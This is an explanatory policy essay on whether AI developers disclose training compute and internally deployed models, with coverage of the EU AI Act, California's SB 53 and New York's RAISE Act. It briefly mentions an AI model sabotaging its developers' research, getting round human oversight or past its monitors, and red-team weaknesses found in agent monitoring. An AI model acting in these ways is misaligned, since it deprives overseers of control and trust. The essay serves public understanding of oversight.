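The usual argument for withholding the size of a training run is that competitors would profit from knowing it. A developer that has spent years and billions of dollars learning what works doesn't want to give the results away. This is a strong reason to withhold details such as the data mixture and failed experiments. It is a weaker reason to withhold total compute, which reveals roughly how much a rival would have to spend but not how to spend it. The total can still be informative, because a company that knows GPT-5 did better with a smaller run can infer that post-training is worth more money. But Epoch AI reached that conclusion without OpenAI's figures within two months of the model's release, and competitors with their own laboratories could presumably do the same.

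Security gives a developer good reason to keep detailed plans from everyone, since they might help a hostile government or a careless company build a dangerous model. A single compute figure would help them much less. It is also hard to see how knowing GPT-4's compute would help somebody misuse GPT-4, since a swindler who wants it to write fraudulent letters needs only an account. Perhaps the most plausible worry is that publishing large figures would encourage other developers to match them and speed up a race. But rivals can already tell there is a race from the enormous data centres that developers announce.

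Some companies gave Wan and colleagues weaker reasons for not taking part in the index. One said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

DeepSeek's experience suggests a better reason to withhold a figure, which is that an honest one can leave the public more confused than none. But a developer can reduce that risk by publishing two labelled figures, the compute for the final run and the total including experiments. Wan and colleagues ask for each separately. If DeepSeek had given both, a journalist looking for the cost of developing the model would have had the right number to report.

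Competition hasn't forced AI developers to disclose the size of their training runs in the way it should have forced film studios to invite critics. One reason may be that people don't agree on which numbers are good. Everyone prefers a better film, but a small training run can show that a company is efficient or that it has fallen behind. DeepSeek published a small number because it wanted credit for thrift. If OpenAI had published a small number for GPT-5, some people would have praised its engineers and others would have said that progress had stalled. Silence about compute is therefore poor evidence that the figure is embarrassing.

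### Telling a regulator

A developer can disclose the size of a training run to regulators without making it public. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers who put a new general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation, and officials must protect trade secrets. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

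The public gets much less, because the Act requires a developer to publish a summary of its training content but not the amount of compute it used. An official who asked could eventually find out whether GPT-5 really took less compute than GPT-4.5, while everyone else would still depend on estimates. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Union's voluntary code of practice for such models were slightly more transparent than others, but mostly about matters such as usage policies. They chose which models to score in May 2025, before the duties applied, so their results can't show whether the law has changed anything.

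This arrangement resolves most of the developers' objections, because an official can check a figure without passing it to a competitor. It resembles the plan that OpenAI described in 2023, except that the regulator, not the company, decides when to ask. It is also honest, just as the man in the garden doesn't deceive the woman next door by showing his drawings only to the planning officer.

A confidential filing can't correct what a developer has told the public. Suppose a company advertises that it developed a model for $6 million, when that was the price of the final run alone, and sends the AI Office documents showing that the whole project used ten times as much computing as that run. The company has still misled everyone who read the advertisement. If the official who receives the documents has to keep them secret, only the company can correct the claim.

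## AI models kept inside the company

The developers that wouldn't say how much computing went into a model had still told the public that the model existed. A developer can also finish a model, have its own staff use it and tell nobody outside. This is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

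Nearly every large AI model is kept inside the company for some time before it is sold, because engineers have to test it, train it to refuse harmful requests and find ways to run it cheaply. During this time, staff already use the model to write code, produce training data and help design later models, often under fewer restrictions than customers face. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research.

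### Why the best released model looks like the best one

In January 2023, millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time and could easily have assumed it was the limit of what AI could do. OpenAI's staff had already been using GPT-4, a much better model, for several months.

The mistake is natural because people can try only the models on offer, and public rankings mostly compare those. With ordinary products, the best thing a company sells is usually close to the best thing it can make. AI developers also like to announce their successes, so silence about a better model looks like evidence that there isn't one.

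Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain company has a much better model in-house, and that a company with such a model would boast about it 80% of the time. If she hears nothing, she should lower the chance to about 17%. But if the company has stopped boasting without saying so, the chance is still 50%, and its silence misleads her just as the refinery manager's silence misled the town.

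Companies may well become less eager to publicize their models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, 20 participants gave a clear opinion on what companies would do with models that could carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The main reason for secrecy was that a company could speed up its own research without helping its rivals. Commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting would work against secrecy. Twenty opinions are weak evidence for a forecast, but the participants know the industry.

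One participant described a compromise in which a company trains a large model, keeps it, and sells cheaper models trained to imitate it. Customers would still get regular new products, and they couldn't tell from those products that the large model existed.

### How far ahead the internal models are

*Under the Radar*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, says that in early 2026 top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, gives no calculation for this figure. Its example is OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Because o3 had been publicly announced, the example shows how long customers can wait for a model, but it is little evidence of how long a company can keep one secret.

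The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another American think tank, has published more detail. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) says that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. GPT-5 was tested for at least three weeks before its release in 2025. Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks before announcing the model in April 2026.

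Delaney and colleagues conclude that the internal period has become shorter. This is plausible, since competition has increased, but the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 measure different things. The three weeks given for GPT-5 are how long METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to it. OpenAI's own staff may have had it for much longer, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

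An internal model's lead in capability depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the delay before release. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A model two months ahead of the public one could then complete tasks about 40% longer, and a model six months ahead could complete tasks nearly three times as long. If progress sped up, a two-month delay would produce a larger lead. If a company never releases a model, the delay can't be measured because there is no release date.

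In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that working at a leading AI developer would be as informative as seeing what he would know as an outsider about two and a half months later. He says that the company staff he asked mostly gave similar answers.

This figure measures something different from the America First Policy Institute's two months, so it supports the institute's figure less than it seems to. Shlegeris estimated the value of everything an employee learns, and he gave most weight to how companies train models to behave safely. He thought staff no longer learned about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders did. He is also an unusually well-informed outsider who constantly talks to company researchers and hears the rumours, so someone who relies on newspapers would be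 further behind.

### What the public knew, and when

When a developer keeps information about an internal model secret, what it withholds matters more than how long it withholds it. The developer can withhold the model's existence, its capabilities, or what employees are using it for, and it can disclose one of these without the others.

OpenAI withheld information about GPT-4's capabilities until it released the model in March 2023, and then disclosed that it had spent about six months using and testing it. The public therefore learned the length of the delay only after it was over. Shlegeris says he would have liked to know earlier that GPT-4 was qualitatively more intelligent than people might have expected.

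He also says that OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. He counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. That probably overstates how long the model was kept secret, because Q* was a research project rather than a finished model. But OpenAI was also hiding a method, reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, that became very important to the field. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method too, which would mean its staff misjudged how much they were hiding.

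In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, which it released the following month, was a different model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the olympiad model was still months away from release. Anyone who had followed the news knew that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than the one it was selling, so the announcement corrected the assumption that the best released model is the best there is. However, outsiders can't learn from a good olympiad score what else a model can do, or what work the company is giving it.

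Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos Preview was later but fuller. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026, when its staff had been using an early version since 24 February. It published detailed test results and reported a large advance in the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. It gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and explained that a general release would help people attack major operating systems and browsers. It also disclosed some details of internal use. Staff had used the model widely in the later stages of its development, after a 24-hour period of testing for dangerous behaviour, and reported that it made them, on average, four times as productive.

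For those six weeks, people who relied on Anthropic's announcements didn't know about the model. Afterwards they knew more about it than they had ever known about some models they could use. By June, Anthropic was offering its successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had reduced abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

Outsiders have also learned about internal models through a leak. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Developers make many versions of each model, so this isn't evidence that xAI had 52 systems better than the one it was selling.

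### The case for telling people

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing a model just before its release comes too late. That timing works for a toy, which mainly endangers the child who plays with it, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even before it is released. A foreign government might steal it, an employee might use it to attack someone, or the model might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, for instance by sabotaging their research.

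METR adds that a company that develops such models in secret exposes people to danger "without the public's knowledge or consent". It asks companies to disclose how they decide whether to train larger models, how they will report dangerous capabilities, and how they limit the risks of internal use. It also wants stronger protection for employees who reveal that a company isn't following its own policies.

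METR gives the example of an image model without the usual restrictions, which can produce realistic photographs of almost anything. People who know about it can be suspicious of a surprising photograph, but people who don't have good reason to trust it, since as far as they know nobody could have faked it. The company's silence leaves them open to anyone who gets hold of the model and wants to fool them, though the silence itself doesn't give them the false belief.

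Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies AI models that deceive their users, are more concerned about a company gaining power unnoticed. If its models sped up its research, and it used the results to build better models, it could pull far ahead of everyone else while its public products improved at the usual pace, leaving governments with little warning. They propose "targeted transparency", in which the company tells selected employees and government agencies what an internal system can do and how the company is controlling it, before putting it to work.

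*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) turns these demands into a list of questions in four categories. The questions also cover publicly available models if staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research, because a model may do riskier work inside the company than outside it.

- Capabilities: how the internal models are related to the public ones, how well they do on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
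- Usage: what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to get a model past its monitors.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if a model behaves worryingly.

For companies that find this too much, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions: what worrying behaviour the company watches for, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones in important fields, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training process humans review. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes.

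The second category comes closest to covering a model's purpose. An outsider who knows that a model summarises meetings will worry less than one who knows that the same model writes the training data for its successor. But the list doesn't include why the company built the model or what it hopes to achieve with the next one. Charnock and colleagues are interested in purpose mainly because it affects the risk.

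A company could understate what its models can do, and outsiders couldn't check its answers by testing a model they had never seen. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a record that others could later use against them. That seems optimistic, since a record is useful only if someone finds out the truth. Outside inspection is more promising. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

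### The case for keeping quiet

The main reasons for silence are theft, racing and misuse, and each supports a different amount of it.

Companies have good reason to worry about theft. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. METR concedes in a footnote that hiding a model's existence or abilities makes it somewhat more secure, since thieves can't target a model they haven't heard of. But foreign intelligence services can safely assume that every leading developer has unreleased models. They may not know which company has just made a breakthrough, what the model can do or how the company guards it. As with the American satellites, the case for hiding these details is much stronger than the case for hiding the models' existence.

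Disclosure could also speed up a race. If a company revealed that it had moved half its computing from customers to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such figures to regulators instead of the public. But a company that hears nothing from its main competitor may also assume that the competitor is far ahead and cut short its own safety tests.

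The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold access to a model, but not to hide that the model exists. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model, with figures drawn from tests of five real AI models, to compare a public release with one in which defenders get the newest model first. In the calculation, giving defenders a head start lowered the frequency of attacks by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26. Real attackers may behave differently, but the reasoning is simple. Defenders can use the time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. They can only do this if they know about the model, so the company can't stay completely silent. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but announced what it could do, which let software companies without access know that they should hurry to fix weaknesses.

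A less respectable reason for secrecy is to avoid embarrassment. A company may not want people to know that its models work for days without supervision or that its safeguards failed a test. Charnock and colleagues accept that no form of disclosure can entirely prevent this embarrassment. They also report METR's concern that a company that has to publish whatever it finds may stop looking very hard. Confidential reviews reduce that temptation, but the public then has to rely on reviewers who can't tell it what they saw.

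### Whether the silence deceives

A company that says nothing about a model usually withholds information without deceiving anyone, because people in the industry know that developers have better models than they sell. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model. Outsiders don't know what it has built, but they don't take its silence to mean that it has built nothing.

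Ordinary customers are less likely to know about this practice, and what a company tells them can mislead them. Suppose a developer releases a model and calls it "our most capable model" while its engineers are using a better one. If the company knows this, it is lying. If it writes "the most capable model we have released", the sentence is true, but many readers will miss the last three words and form the same false belief. They would be much less likely to do so if the company added that it was testing stronger models internally. This disclosure would do the company little harm, because its rivals already know about the testing and would learn nothing about any particular model.

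Past announcements also affect whether silence is misleading. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people could reasonably expect that if it had another model that was much better at breaking into computers, it would say so within a few weeks. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026. These reports don't show that Anthropic misled anyone, since a company needs time to test a model before it can describe it accurately. But a developer that decides to stop making such announcements should say so.

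This puts more open developers at a disadvantage. Safe Superintelligence can keep quiet about a dangerous model without disappointing anyone's expectations, while a company that usually discloses such things can't. The open company can always end the expectation by announcing that it no longer promises to disclose them, so the disadvantage is less unfair than it may seem.

### Danger without notice

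Suppose the man digging in his garden is building a store for dynamite. He hasn't told the woman next door anything, and she has formed no belief about the hole. He hasn't deceived her, but she has a much more serious complaint than she would if he were building a bomb shelter. He has put her in danger and, by keeping quiet, has taken away her chance to object, call the authorities or move out.

For similar reasons, American regulators called International Harvester's silence about its tractors' boiling fuel unfair rather than deceptive. METR's complaint about secret AI models is also closer to a complaint of unfairness than one of deception.

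The comparison isn't exact, because a farmer who knew about the fuel could leave the cap alone, while a member of the public who learned that a company was using a model skilled at cyberattacks couldn't do much to protect herself. But a bank could repair its software sooner, an official could ask how the company would keep the model from being stolen, and legislators could decide whether to allow such models at all. The duty to tell is therefore strongest towards those who can act on the information, and a company can fulfil much of it without a public announcement.

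But telling people about a risk doesn't get their consent to it. If the man puts up a sign reading "Dynamite", his neighbours are no safer, and they haven't agreed to live next to dynamite. A company that publishes a frank account of a dangerous internal model has been honest about the risk, but it still needs a good reason for imposing it.

The woman most needs to know that the hole contains dynamite and how he guards it. She has less need to know whether the dynamite is for clearing tree stumps or for a firework display. Likewise, an AI company has a fairly strong claim to keep its plans to itself, as Disney did in Florida, but a much weaker claim to keep quiet about danger. Plans and dangers are sometimes hard to separate. If a company is using a model to design the next one, that is both a commercial secret and one of the facts an outsider would most want to know in order to judge the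 risk.

### What the law requires

Laws in Europe, California and New York now deal with some of this, mostly by requiring companies to report to officials.

Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes the computing threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The developer has two weeks from when the model passes the threshold, or from when the developer knows that it will. Since developers plan the computing for a large training run in advance, the duty can arise before the run is finished. The developer has to show that the model meets the condition, but doesn't have to explain what it wants the model for.

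*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines in detail the open question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act applies to developers who place general-purpose models on the European market and to those who put an AI system into service in the Union, which includes supplying it "for own use". An American developer whose staff in a European office use an internal system might therefore fall under the Act. But the Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal deployment except where the research exemption applies. A company would struggle to claim the exemption for a model that writes its commercial software, but would have a better case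 for one it uses only to run experiments.

The Union's voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers who sign it must describe to the AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline the techniques they intend to use to develop it over the next six months. This is the closest of these rules to a duty to state a purpose. But Kwon and Casper point out that developers owe these detailed reports when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal system, officials would mainly have to rely on the company's general safety framework.

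California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The developer must review its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively", that officials receive summaries without the underlying test results, and that nobody independent has to check them.

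SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This resembles the rule on half-truths in American securities law. If a developer told the public that its models couldn't help anyone carry out a major cyberattack while its staff were using one that could, a court could examine that claim. A developer that never mentioned the internal model would have made no such claim, but it would still have to report to the state on the model's risk.

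New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, including the quarterly summaries, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York also requires developers to register, so officials will know which companies to ask, but they will still have to rely on those companies to tell them which models exist.

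The federal government has asked for less. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which officials can test powerful models for up to 30 days before a developer gives them to other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute complains that the scheme may miss models that a developer doesn't plan to release, although the order also lets officials and developers discuss models still in development. The institute found a similar gap in the export controls that the Commerce Department briefly placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month. The controls barred foreign staff from using those two models, but apparently not from using a better model that the company hadn't yet announced. The institute proposes that developers disclose any model to the government as soon as it matches or surpasses their best existing one, whether or not they plan to release it.

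None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public why it is training a model, or even that it has finished one. If a company in California builds a model only to help it design the next one, the state should eventually receive a summary of the risks. If the company has signed the European code and later sells the model in Europe, the AI Office should also receive a description of how staff used it. Customers will learn of the model only if the company chooses to tell them or somebody leaks its existence.
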